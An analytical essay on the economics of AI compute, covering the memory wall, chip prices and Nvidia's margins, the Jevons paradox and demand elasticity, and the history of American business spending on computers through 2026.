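A simple formula shows how slow memory can leave a chip idle. If a task needs a certain number of operations and has to move a certain number of bytes, then

time ≥ the larger of (operations / peak speed) and (bytes / memory bandwidth).

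Suppose a chip can do 200 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and a task needs only 100 operations per byte. The arithmetic circuits then sit idle at least half the time. A new chip with twice the arithmetic speed but the same memory speed has twice the rated performance, yet the task takes just as long and the circuits are idle at least three-quarters of the time.

Engineers call this limit the memory wall. In the MIT data, 16-bit speed per unit of memory bandwidth grew by 32.5% a year, which compounds to about 17-fold in a decade. A program would have to do about 17 times as much arithmetic with each byte to keep a new chip as busy as one from ten years earlier.

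High-bandwidth memory (HBM) slowed the gap's growth. When Nvidia adopted it for data-centre GPUs in 2016, the top bandwidth rose from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second. But chips with HBM also cost more, so their bandwidth per dollar improved only slightly faster than that of chips with ordinary graphics memory, and their memory size per dollar improved no faster. HBM is now the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI.

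AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with many steps, put particular strain on memory. The system stores intermediate results for all the text so far to avoid recalculating everything at each step. SemiAnalysis explains that these results fill the HBM in long conversations, so the system has to move some of them to slower memory. It also has to transfer them between chips quickly. A chip's operations per second don't measure how much memory it has or how fast it can move data.

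### Peak speed and useful work

Every estimate so far uses the peak speed on the specification sheet. Nvidia calculates that speed at the chip's boost clock, which a GPU can sustain only briefly before it gets too hot. How far actual speed falls short of the peak varies a great deal between chips and tasks. This variation can distort estimated growth rates, which would be unaffected if all chips fell short by the same proportion.

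In a test published by Nvidia, a rack of GB300 chips served 57.5 AI agents per chip at once while still responding quickly enough, about 41 times as many as the 1.4 served by the older H200. The B300 has only about 3.5 times the peak performance of the H200, but that comparison leaves out the advantage of the rack, which connects 72 chips closely enough to share the work of one large model. These are the vendor's own results on a task that suits its newest product, so they are a poor guide to the average workload.

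Independent estimates show the same pattern, though a weaker one. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured by 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The agent figure uses a new index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Peak operations have therefore recently understated progress in running agents, even though arithmetic capacity has grown faster than memory over the long run. Better connections between chips let a whole rack pool its memory, which partly makes up for each chip's memory limits.

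### The rest of the bill

A chip needs a server, a network and a building with power and cooling. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, these add substantially to the cost of the chips, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips are rated for. A dollar spent on a complete data centre therefore buys much less performance than a dollar spent on chips alone.

The omission probably distorts the growth rate less. Many of the extra costs, such as power supplies and cooling, rise with the electricity the chips use. Epoch AI finds that computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so the power needed for each dollar's worth of chips has stayed roughly flat. In the MIT data, launch prices rose by 15% a year and rated power by only 5%, so power per dollar fell. In both cases, the costs tied to electricity grew no faster than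 the cost of the chips, unless data-centre capacity became much more expensive per watt.

### Nvidia's margin and Google's procurement cost

In the table of chips bought in 2025, Google's TPU v6e appears to offer two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Most of that advantage may come from the way Epoch AI prices the chips. For Nvidia, it uses what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so for them it uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. Outside customers who rent a TPU from Google also pay Google's margin, which the series leaves out.

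Nvidia reported a gross margin of 73.4% for the quarter to October 2025 and 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs. At 73.4%, customers pay almost four times what the products cost to make. If that margin applied to the GB300, selling the chip at production cost would raise its performance per dollar from 2.33 to nearly 9, well above the TPU v6e's 5.88. The comparison is rough, because the margin covers everything Nvidia sells and the TPU price includes a partner's profit. But it suggests that Google's advantage comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin rather than from cheaper engineering.

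Companies that can design their own chips, such as Google, get more performance for their money, but other buyers can't get those chips at procurement cost.

The mix of prices has little effect on the trend, because Nvidia dominates spending. Leaving out the TPU v6e and Trainium2 would lower the average for the last quarter of 2025 from 2.32 to 2.18. For the Nvidia chips that the table lists by name, performance per dollar rose from 0.75 in the first quarter to 2.13 in the last, or 46% a year. The increase for all chips over the same period was 40% a year, so the cheap in-house chips cannot be the source of the growth.

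### Chips bought in 2026

Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) dashboard, updated on 5 November, still gives 49% a year as the current rate, but that is the trend for 2023 to 2025.

The mix of chips has shifted toward newer models. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Epoch AI estimates that the number of Google TPUs shipped through Broadcom, Google's main manufacturing partner, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip shipped was about a fifth faster. Google and Broadcom have also begun to sell TPUs directly to other companies. Once Epoch AI includes the prices those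 customers pay, the TPU's measured performance per dollar will probably fall, even if the chip itself doesn't change.

More expensive memory has the opposite effect. According to the South Korean news report *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화* (박, 2026), Nvidia expects its adjusted gross margin to fall from 74.9% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027, because memory costs more and it cannot easily raise prices on orders it has already agreed. Customers with those orders are still paying the old price, and Nvidia is absorbing the extra cost.

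Prices on new orders will reflect the higher component costs. Nvidia aims to bring its margin back to 72–73% in the financial year that ends in January 2028. A price rise of about 4% would achieve this if production costs stayed at the level implied by the forecast, but further increases in memory costs would require a larger one. The GB300 offered about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200, and a 4% price rise would cancel only a small part of a gain that size. A customer reordering the same chip would pay more for the same performance.

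## When cheaper compute raises total spending

When a dollar buys 50% more compute, a buyer can do the same work for a third less money or take on so much new work that total spending rises. The debate among economists over which is more likely began with coal, long before computers existed.

### Jevons on coal and steam engines

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that he expected more efficient engines and furnaces to make Britain burn more coal. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to hope, as many people then did, that greater efficiency would make up for a dwindling supply.

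Jevons reasoned that the coal an industry burns is the number of plants multiplied by the average amount each one burns. If ironmakers find a way to use less coal per ton of iron, their profits rise, which attracts new capital, and the price of iron falls. Buyers then want more iron, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. If this did not happen within a single industry, Jevons expected that industry's progress to stimulate others that burned coal.

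Jevons's most striking example was the Scottish iron trade. Ironmakers there had cut the coal needed per ton of iron to less than a third of its former amount, and their total coal consumption had then grown tenfold, which implies that they were making more than thirty times as much iron. The fuel saving probably doesn't explain all of that growth. A writer Jevons quoted attributed the trade's expansion only "in some part" to the hot blast, which saved fuel by preheating the air for the furnace.

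Steam engines had a similar history. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, so, as Jevons put it, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Thomas Newcomen, John Smeaton and James Watt each reduced the waste. By 1859 the best engines raised at least ten times as much water per bushel of coal as the average engine of 1769, and people were using steam to drain mines, supply towns with water and drive factory machinery. Jevons expected better engines to be used for ploughing and pumping sewage, and to largely replace sailing ships.

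Jevons measured coal use in tons, not money, and the improvements he described were in the machines that burned coal, not in its price. Even in his original argument, the outcome depended on what the coal was used for. He excluded household fires, which burned about a third of the total. He thought families could burn less by giving up some comfort, and that most of the coal they saved would remain for later generations.

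### The condition for spending to rise

Jevons compared coal to taxes and tolls, where a lower rate often brings in more revenue. This happens only if trade grows by a larger factor than the rate falls. Likewise, a lower price for compute raises total spending only if the amount bought grows by a larger factor than the price falls.

Spending is E = pQ, where p is the price and Q the quantity. If the elasticity of demand is ε, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity by ε%, so spending changes by about (ε − 1)%.

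Larger changes need an exact formula. If the elasticity is the same at every price, then Q = k × p^(−ε), where k reflects the size of the market, and

E = k × p^(1 − ε).

Halving the price multiplies spending by 2^(ε − 1), where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Spending falls to 0.71 times its old level at an elasticity of 0.5, stays the same at 1, and rises to 1.41 times at 1.5.

So far this treats compute as the thing people want. In practice they want results, such as an answered question or a finished program, and a result can become cheaper because chips get cheaper or because better software needs less compute. Suppose each result takes n operations at a price of p each, and compute is the only cost. A result then costs np, and with demand of the same form as before,

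results bought = k × (np)^(−ε)

compute used = n × results = k × n^(1 − ε) × p^(−ε)

spending = p × compute = k × (np)^(1 − ε).

Spending depends only on the product np, so halving p through cheaper chips has the same effect on it as halving n through more efficient software. Cheaper chips raise compute use at any positive elasticity, but more efficient software raises it only if the elasticity is above one. The table shows both halvings, with every starting value set to one.

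| Elasticity | Results bought | Compute used if chips cost half as much | Compute used if software needs half as much | Spending, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The better steam engine corresponds to the software column. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency improvement the rebound effect, and express it as a percentage of the expected saving. If software needs 1% less compute per result and people buy 0.4% more results, compute use falls by only 0.6%, so the rebound is 40%. In this simple case, the rebound is the elasticity written as a percentage. A rebound above 100% is called the Jevons paradox, or backfire.

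Growing use of compute during decades of falling chip prices is not by itself an example of the paradox, because people buy more of something when its price falls.

Over a long enough period, a small difference in elasticity has a large effect on total spending. If the price falls by a factor of a trillion, spending drops to about a sixteenth of its starting level at an elasticity of 0.9 and rises about sixteenfold at 1.1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) cites studies whose estimates for cloud computing fall on both sides of one, from about 0.5 to 1.2.

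Spending can rise as prices fall even when the elasticity is well below one, because demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to price, such as a larger economy or a new invention. At the recent rate of improvement in AI chips, the price of performance falls by about a third a year. With an elasticity of 0.5, that alone would reduce spending by 18% a year. Spending would still rise if demand at any given price grew by more than 22% a year.

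### Where strong demand could come from

Many possible uses of compute are worth slightly less than they cost and become worthwhile only when the price falls. Suppose the number of uses worth at least v dollars per unit of compute is

N(v) = k × v^(−α),

and each use needs one unit. Buyers will carry out every use worth at least the price, so they buy k × p^(−α) units, and the elasticity of demand is α. If the price halves, spending rises only when the newly affordable uses outnumber all the existing ones, which requires α to be above one.

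The steam plough was a use of this kind. In 1865 it was not clearly cheaper than horses, and Jevons thought that a better engine would make it cheaper and therefore common. But there may not be enough such uses at every price, so α may be high at one price and low at another.

#### Better results from the same task

Buyers may also use more compute to do an existing task better. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured the gains from more computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five, steady improvement took exponential increases in computing power.

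A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and judges the positions they lead to, and the number of positions multiplies with each move it looks ahead. If each player has ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead means judging 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means judging a million. Across programs from 1957 to 2019, ten times the computing power went with a gain of 242 points in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. That is about half the gap between a master and a grandmaster. The gain in Go was 246 points.

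Ten times the computing power made three-day temperature forecasts a third of a degree more accurate. In protein folding, the same increase raised the accuracy of predicted shapes by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. At the oil company BP, it raised the share of successful wells by 43 percentage points, although the loss of easy sites lowered that share by 14 points each year.

Thompson and colleagues attribute 49% to 94% of the variation in performance to computing power, including 88% in chess. But software improved over the same years, so its effect is hard to separate from that of computing power. The researchers cite a study estimating that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 processor would have reached the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion, whom IBM needed a supercomputer to beat a few years later.

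Spending on compute need not rise when its use grows exponentially, provided the price falls fast enough. Chess programs used 38% more computing power each year, while Nordhaus estimates that calculations per dollar rose by 57% a year from 1945 to 2006. At those rates, the hardware behind a leading program may have become cheaper, although Thompson and colleagues report that designers generally paid to expand computing power faster than hardware improved.

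What matters is how much each further improvement is worth. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute C brings the same gain, and the buyer values each such gain at w dollars. The buyer chooses C to maximise

w × log₁₀(C) − pC,

and the best choice is pC = w / ln 10, or about 0.43w. If a tenfold increase is worth $1 million, the buyer spends about $434,000 on compute whatever the price. The elasticity is exactly one.

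Spending rises only if later gains are worth more than earlier ones. If each tenfold increase in compute doubles the total value of the result, the same calculation gives an elasticity of about 1.43, and halving the price raises spending by 35%. *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?* (Narayanan and Pace, 2025) quotes a much stronger claim by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote in 2025 that the value of steady increases in intelligence is "super-exponential". If he is right, demand for compute is very elastic, but he was describing his own company's product and the claim is hard to test.

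#### More compute per task

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, turn extra compute into better answers more directly than earlier language models did. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that explore many partial lines of reasoning, judge them and abandon the weak ones. Each extra line uses more tokens, and agents use still more when they call other programs and check their own work.

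*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models a firm that chooses how complex to make the AI system behind its product. Greater complexity makes the system more productive, with diminishing returns, but multiplies the tokens needed per unit of output. In the paper's calibration, a simple prompt has complexity zero, and an agent with complexity five uses ten times as many tokens.

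When tokens become cheaper, token use rises in this model because firms sell more and because they redesign their systems. For a 1% fall in the token price,

ε = % rise in output + (% rise in complexity × % rise in tokens per unit of output for each 1% rise in complexity).

For the agent with a complexity of five, a 1% increase in complexity means 0.9% more tokens. If a 1% fall in the price of tokens raises output by 0.6%, total spending on tokens rises as long as firms also increase complexity by more than about 0.44%.

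Zhang and Zhang call this a structural Jevons paradox. They assume a strong enough redesign response in their formal result, so it doesn't establish that firms respond that strongly. But their equations produce such a response when tokens are very cheap. A firm then adds complexity until tokens take up a roughly fixed share of its product's price. Tokens per unit of output rise by about 1% for each 1% fall in the token price, and any growth in output pushes the elasticity above one.

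That result holds only if added complexity keeps raising output without limit and the product's price doesn't fall. A firm whose agent already does the job well has little reason to make the agent ten times more complex, and competition may force it to lower its price.

#### Larger training runs

More efficient training lets a developer build the same model with less compute or a better model with the same amount. Epoch AI argues that greater efficiency often encourages larger training runs, because each unit of compute yields more performance. The effect depends on the kind of improvement. Some methods work at the largest scales and improve the best models. Others, such as distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, mostly make it cheaper to catch up with them.

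Competition can add to the incentive. In Zhang and Zhang's model, customers compare each AI model with its rivals, so an AI model loses value when the others improve. They assume four developers and a technological frontier that advances 10% a year. Under those assumptions, an AI model that stops improving loses almost 30% of its economic value each year. A developer facing that loss would probably put savings from cheaper training into its next model.

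### Why the response may be too weak

Energy economists have looked for the Jevons paradox in many markets and mostly found rebounds below 100%. Borenstein (2014) examined fuel-efficient cars and efficient lighting in *A Microeconomic Framework for Evaluating Energy Efficiency Rebound And Some Implications*, and concluded that extra use was unlikely to cancel the whole saving but would probably reduce it significantly. *The macro-economic rebound effect and the UK economy* gives a total rebound of about 26% for British efficiency policies from 2000 to 2010. Of that, 15 percentage points are an assumed direct response by users, and 11 come from a model of the wider economy.

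Effects on the wider economy are harder to measure. A household with a lower heating bill may spend the savings on a flight, and cheaper steel may speed up economic growth. Sorrell's *The Rebound Effect* (2007) reviewed the evidence for the UK Energy Research Centre. According to Carbon Commentary's *The rebound effect* (2007), the review tentatively put the economy-wide rebound somewhat below 100%, while some economists thought it was higher.

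One reason for small rebounds is that energy is often only part of the cost of an activity. If fuel makes up a fifth of the cost of driving, a car that uses 10% less fuel makes driving only about 2% cheaper. Even if drivers then travel 2% further, the rebound is only about 20% of the fuel saving. Compute can also be a small part of a product's cost, in which case cheaper compute has little effect on the product's price.

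Businesses can also respond by changing how they produce things. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily they do this. It is the percentage rise in the use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. Under competition and constant returns to scale, the elasticity of demand for an input is

ε = (1 − s)σ + sη,

where s is the input's share of total cost and η is the elasticity of demand for the final product. For an input that makes up a tenth of costs, σ has nine times the weight of η. If η is 2, the input's elasticity is 0.65 when σ is 0.5 and 1.55 when σ is 1.5.

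The paradox is therefore possible in theory. Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*, showed that in standard growth models, greater energy efficiency can increase energy use, both directly and by speeding up economic growth. He named the proposition after two economists who had raised similar concerns in the 1980s, according to *The Energy Rebound Battle* in Issues in Science and Technology. The size of the rebound depended on the elasticity of substitution, and Saunders stressed that he had not proved that efficiency gains actually increase energy use in practice.

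According to *General Equilibrium Rebound* (Lemoine, 2018), the rebound exceeds 100% when the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is above one. This usual threshold assumes that other prices stay fixed, but in a whole economy they also adjust.

Electricity use for computing is a borderline case. Wiesner and colleagues report that computation in data centres grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by about 6%. Electricity per calculation therefore fell by about 84%, but the growth in computing slightly more than offset the saving. Part of that growth would probably have happened without better efficiency, as more people came online and took up new services, so the rebound caused by efficiency may well have been below 100%.

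#### Markets that fill up

Demand for a product can be elastic while most people lack it and inelastic once they have it. Epoch AI gives the example of mobile phones. A person's first phone greatly increases their spending on computing, but a second adds little to what they can do. This means α falls when few unserved uses remain. Epoch AI sees the same pattern in computing as a whole, whose share of the American economy grew until 2000 and then shrank.

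The same could happen to chatbots. Once nearly everyone has a good one for everyday questions, a method that halves the compute needed per answer may halve the total compute used to answer those questions.

Wiesner and colleagues argue that reasoning models have no such natural limit, because more computation keeps improving their performance. They expect users to put even very large efficiency gains into deeper reasoning. But better performance creates demand only if someone is willing to pay for it. In the calculation with constant gains, the buyer always wants better results but spends the same amount as compute gets cheaper. Spending rises only if each improvement is worth more to the buyer than the one before.

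#### Savings that sellers keep

The formulas so far assume that buyers get the full benefit of lower costs, but a seller with few competitors may keep some of it as profit. Suppose better software halves the compute needed for each result, the elasticity of demand is 1.5, and the seller cuts its price by only a quarter. Customers buy 54% more results and spend 15% more on them, but the seller uses 23% less compute. If it had halved its price, its compute use would have risen by 41%.

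Scarce capacity can also keep prices from falling much, even if running costs drop sharply. In Zhang and Zhang's model, the price of a token is the sum of its basic running cost, a markup that grows with the seller's market share, and a premium for scarce capacity. The premium is five times as large when a provider uses 90% of its capacity as when it uses 50%.

High margins may not last. In Jevons's account of the iron industry, higher profits attracted the capital for new furnaces. The same process could lower AI prices if new firms can enter the market, but chip factories and data centres take years to build. Until they are built, cheaper production may increase profits much more than it increases use.

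### The DeepSeek debate

The question became prominent in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models. According to Epoch AI, V3 matched or beat Meta's large model Llama 3 405B, although DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. Some commentators concluded that AI companies would need fewer advanced chips. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, replied that this was another case of the Jevons paradox and said of AI that "we will see its use skyrocket".

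Nadella's reply was about how much people would use AI, not how much anyone would spend on it. Narayanan and Pace suggest that industry leaders' talk of Jevons's coal paradox may obscure a larger ambition by putting it in more comfortable terms. They think the industry's huge investments make the most sense if it expects to take a growing share of whole markets, which means replacing human work.

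Epoch AI agreed with Nadella that spending on compute would probably rise, but rejected the comparison with coal. It pointed out that most studies of modern energy markets find rebounds too small to increase total use, and that results vary by market. For example, more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it, while more efficient cars have mostly saved drivers money. No general law determines whether AI will follow the pattern of water or of cars.

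Epoch AI based its case on the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else people and businesses buy. Cheaper AI takes a larger share of total spending if this elasticity is above one, and a smaller share if it is below one.

Narayanan and Pace work out the same condition for customers who choose between goods made by AI and goods made by people. With the price of the human product set to one, AI's share of spending is

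r = αp^(1 − σ) / [(1 − α) + αp^(1 − σ)],

where p is the price of the AI product and α, in this formula, is AI's share when the two prices are equal. Suppose that share is 10% and the AI product then becomes ten times cheaper. AI's share rises to about 53% if σ is 2, stays at 10% if σ is 1, and falls to about 3% if σ is 0.5. A very low price can't win the market if customers regard the AI product as a poor replacement.

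The elasticity of substitution may increase as AI improves. Narayanan and Pace assume that it starts at zero and grows with the logarithm of computing power. With the starting values they suggest, it would exceed one after about 20 years, but they expect the pace to vary widely between uses, and their calculation leaves out better chips and larger investments. The calculation is of little use as a forecast, but it shows how strongly the outcome depends on quality as well as price.

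Epoch AI also estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in a language model's initial training had fallen by a factor of about three each year, while spending on AI compute had grown more than a thousandfold. This is strong evidence that greater efficiency doesn't have to reduce spending, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase, since investors were also responding to models' new abilities and expected profits.

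Epoch AI's central claim is that if AI could do all human work, businesses would have reason to spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages. That would be a hundredfold increase even before any economic growth, because workers receive about 60% of American GDP, while computing hardware accounted for about 0.6% when Epoch AI wrote. If progress stopped at chatbots, Epoch AI expected the market to saturate and spending to decline. Agents, which it described in 2025 as a goal of AI companies, are now commercial products. This makes it much less plausible that progress will stop at chatbots, but it doesn't show how much of the wage bill will move to compute.

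Replacing labour raises spending on compute most clearly when AI first takes over a task. Suppose a company pays someone $100 for a task, and an AI system becomes able to do it with $10 of compute. Spending on compute for that task rises from nothing to $10. If the cost then halves, spending falls to $5 for the same amount of work, and rises above $10 only if the company orders more than twice as much. Spending on compute would approach today's wage bill only if compute were scarce enough to cost nearly as much as the workers it replaces, or if people wanted far more of the work once it was cheap.

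## What happened to total spending on computing

Between 1959 and 2000, the price of computers in the official American index fell by a factor of about 2,600, and businesses' spending on them grew from almost nothing to 1% of GDP. Over the next sixteen years, the price fell by another two-thirds, but spending as a share of GDP almost halved. That share reached a record in 2026, when computers were getting more expensive.

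### Computers' share of the American economy

Each share in this table is private businesses' investment in computers and peripheral equipment, from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), divided by the total in BEA's *Gross Domestic Product* series. The shares exclude phones and laptops that households buy, which count as consumption. They also exclude a company's payments to a cloud provider, but include the provider's own servers.

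| Year | Investment in computers (billions of dollars) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 0.02 | 0.004% |
| 1970 | 2.7 | 0.25% |
| 1984 | 31.6 | 0.78% |
| 1991 | 37.7 | 0.61% |
| 2000 | 103.2 | 1.01% |
| 2003 | 79.9 | 0.70% |
| 2010 | 99.6 | 0.66% |
| 2016 | 99.5 | 0.53% |
| 2024 | 178.7 | 0.61% |
| 2025 | 270.7 | 0.88% |
| Second quarter of 2026, annual rate | 406.4 | 1.25% |

The quarterly share peaked at 1.05% during the dot-com years, in the second quarter of 1999, and businesses did not exceed that until the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 0.6%, from early 2025, is consistent with the share at the end of 2024, but the share was already 0.74% in the first quarter of 2025.

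### Did the market fill up?

Epoch AI attributes the fall in the share after 2000 to saturation, which would mean that demand for computers had switched from elastic to inelastic.

A rough calculation can test this. Suppose that businesses' demand for computers at any given price grows in line with the economy. If the share of GDP goes from S₀ to S₁ while the price falls from p₀ to p₁, then

ε = 1 + ln(S₁ / S₀) / ln(p₀ / p₁).

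The result is only an apparent elasticity, because the calculation treats every change in the share as an effect of price. The table uses BEA's price index for computers.

| Period | Fall in price | Share of GDP | Apparent elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1984 | 92% | 0.25% to 0.78% | 1.44 |
| 1984–1991 | 56% | 0.78% to 0.61% | 0.70 |
| 1991–2000 | 84% | 0.61% to 1.01% | 1.27 |
| 2000–2003 | 36% | 1.01% to 0.70% | 0.17 |
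| 2003–2010 | 47% | 0.70% to 0.66% | 0.92 |

These figures fit Epoch AI's reading only loosely. Demand also looked inelastic between 1984 and 1991, but the share then rose again as offices connected their computers and companies moved onto the web, so any market saturation in the 1980s was temporary.

All these figures are probably too far from one, because the official index very likely understates how much cheaper computing became and is not adjusted for general inflation. For the same change in spending, a larger fall in price gives an elasticity closer to one. For 1970 to 2000 as a whole, the official index gives an apparent elasticity of 1.26. Nordhaus's rates imply that the real cost of a calculation fell almost two-millionfold over those years, which gives 1.10.

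#### The dot-com crash

Nine-tenths of the fall in the share between 2000 and 2010 had happened by 2003, much too fast for gradual market saturation to be the cause. During the dot-com crash, businesses' spending on computers fell from an annual rate of $106 billion in the third quarter of 2000 to $80 billion a year later.

Businesses' purchases of computers also fell, by 13% between the first and third quarters of 2001 in BEA's *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index*, although the average price that year was 17% lower than in 2000. Even when demand is inelastic, a lower price does not by itself make businesses buy less. They must have wanted fewer computers at any given price, so the 0.17 for 2000–2003 is very weak evidence of how buyers respond to prices.

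The boom distorts the 1990s figure in the opposite direction, because some of the buyers were internet companies spending their investors' money. Measuring from 1991 to 2010 includes both the boom and the crash. Over that period, the official price fell by a factor of 18 and the share of GDP rose only slightly, from 0.61% to 0.66%, which gives an apparent elasticity of 1.03.

#### Cloud services

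Businesses spent almost exactly as much on computers in 2016 as in 2010, while GDP grew by 25%. The crash cannot explain this. The official price fell by only 8% over those years, so the formula gives a negative elasticity and is of no use here. Coyle and Hampton's estimates suggest that the price of processing fell much faster.

Saturation is one possible explanation, but Epoch AI's example is mobile phones, a consumer market, and the investment figures exclude household purchases. For saturation to explain those figures, businesses must also have run out of uses for computers.

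Moving to cloud services can also reduce the number of servers bought. Suppose ten companies each own a server that is busy 15% of the time. Together they have enough work for one and a half servers. If their busy hours differ, a cloud provider might serve all ten with three machines, so the same amount of calculation requires 70% fewer servers. As with more efficient software, this lowers spending unless the cheaper service attracts enough new work to offset the savings.

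Saturation should also have slowed the growth in use, but there is little sign that it did. Wiesner and colleagues cite 550% growth in data-centre computation between 2010 and 2018, or 26% a year. That figure covers the whole world and excludes office computers, so it does not rule out saturation in parts of the American market. But it suggests that businesses were getting more calculation from each machine they paid for, rather than that they had all the calculation they wanted.

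#### Offshore production

Investment includes everything businesses in the United States buy as capital equipment, wherever it is made, so the falling share of American GDP is not explained by American companies moving much of their computer manufacturing abroad. A $1 million server from Taiwan adds $1 million to investment, and BEA subtracts the same amount as an import when it calculates GDP.

Close to 90% of the computers in the current data-centre boom are imports, according to the economist Furman in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026). Inside the Suits' *Said equipment investment hit a record* quotes BEA as saying that it measured this year's rise in equipment investment, most of it in computers, "based primarily on data for imports". These figures therefore still count computers even though their production has moved offshore. They exclude servers that an American company installs in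 a foreign data centre, which would lower the share.

The record up to 2016 is therefore weaker evidence for a switch from elastic to inelastic demand than it first appears. If elasticity had stayed close to one for the whole period, a boom, a crash and better use of machines would have produced much the same figures.

### The rise since 2023

The share of GDP rose from 0.52% in the third quarter of 2023 to 1.25% in the second quarter of 2026, and lower computer prices did not cause the increase. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, businesses' spending on computers rose by 72% while BEA's price index for them rose by 5%. Businesses therefore bought about 64% more computers, as BEA measures them, so demand must have grown for some reason other than lower prices.

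Prices then rose faster, at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026). Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) reports that, in the first official estimate, price-adjusted investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4% that quarter. Together these rates imply that dollar spending was growing by about 55% a year. GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 6.2%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Computers' share of GDP would then have been about 1.4%. It may have been slightly higher, because Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) notes that BEA's second estimate raised AI-related investment, along with AI-related imports.

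Furman estimates that a broader measure, which adds communications equipment and data-centre buildings, comes to about 2.5% of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. That is more than the telecoms and fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s reached. The spending adds much less than its total to American output. In Furman's simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model, data-centre spending above its earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026 but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because most of the equipment was imported.

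Meanwhile, private investment in everything except computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, according to Furman. McKinsey Global Institute's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* finds that total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP in the three years after ChatGPT's launch, although data-centre investment tripled. Baker argues that AI companies are drawing construction workers and other resources away from the rest of the economy, which would mean that part of the rise in computing's share has come at the expense of other investment.

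### Spending on AI chips

Performance per dollar has risen quickly for AI chips, though not for whole computers. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, worldwide spending on AI chips grew about 16-fold, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Each dollar bought 2.5 times as much performance by the end of that period, so the total performance bought per quarter rose about 40-fold (15.9 × 2.54).

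An apparent elasticity follows from dividing the logarithm of the rise in quantity by the logarithm of the fall in price:

ln 40.3 / ln 2.54 = 3.70 / 0.93 ≈ 4.

If the true elasticity were four, halving the price of AI chips would raise spending on them eightfold. The studies of cloud computing that Hull and Sattath cite found elasticities of only about 0.5 to 1.2.

Splitting the three years into shorter periods shows what is wrong with the calculation.

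| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Performance bought | Apparent elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q3 2024 | × 8.6 | × 1.13 | × 9.7 | 19 |
| Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | × 1.6 | × 2.19 | × 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Q3 2025 to Q4 2025 | × 1.2 | × 1.02 | × 1.2 | 8 |
| Whole period | × 15.9 | × 2.54 | × 40 | 4 |

Most of the growth in spending came before the middle of 2024. Performance per dollar had hardly improved by then, so buyers were not responding to cheaper chips. Epoch AI describes a surge, led by Nvidia's H100, in capacity for training and running AI after the release of the first ChatGPT and GPT-4. Developers then had a product that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use, and investors were willing to pay for larger models. As a result, people wanted far more computing than before at any given price.

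How much demand grew at a given price depends on the true elasticity, ε. If elasticity is constant, a 2.54-fold fall in price multiplies spending by 2.54^(ε − 1), and growth in demand at a given price must account for the rest of the 16-fold rise. That growth must have been 25-fold if the elasticity is 0.5, 16-fold if it is one, 10-fold if it is 1.5, and more than sixfold even if it is two. Cheaper performance could have been the main cause of the rise in spending only if the elasticity were well above two.

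The figure of 1.6 for the year to the third quarter of 2025 looks more reasonable, because performance per dollar did double in that year. But it is probably too high as a measure of the response to price, because improvements in AI models also raised demand. Limited chip supply could instead make it too low by preventing customers from buying as much as they wanted.

The main source of growth in computing performance also changed, from extra spending in 2024 to better chips in 2025. In the year to the last quarter of 2024, spending rose 2.5-fold and performance per dollar rose by 44%. In the following year, spending rose by 56% and performance per dollar by 81%.

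### What the cloud companies spend

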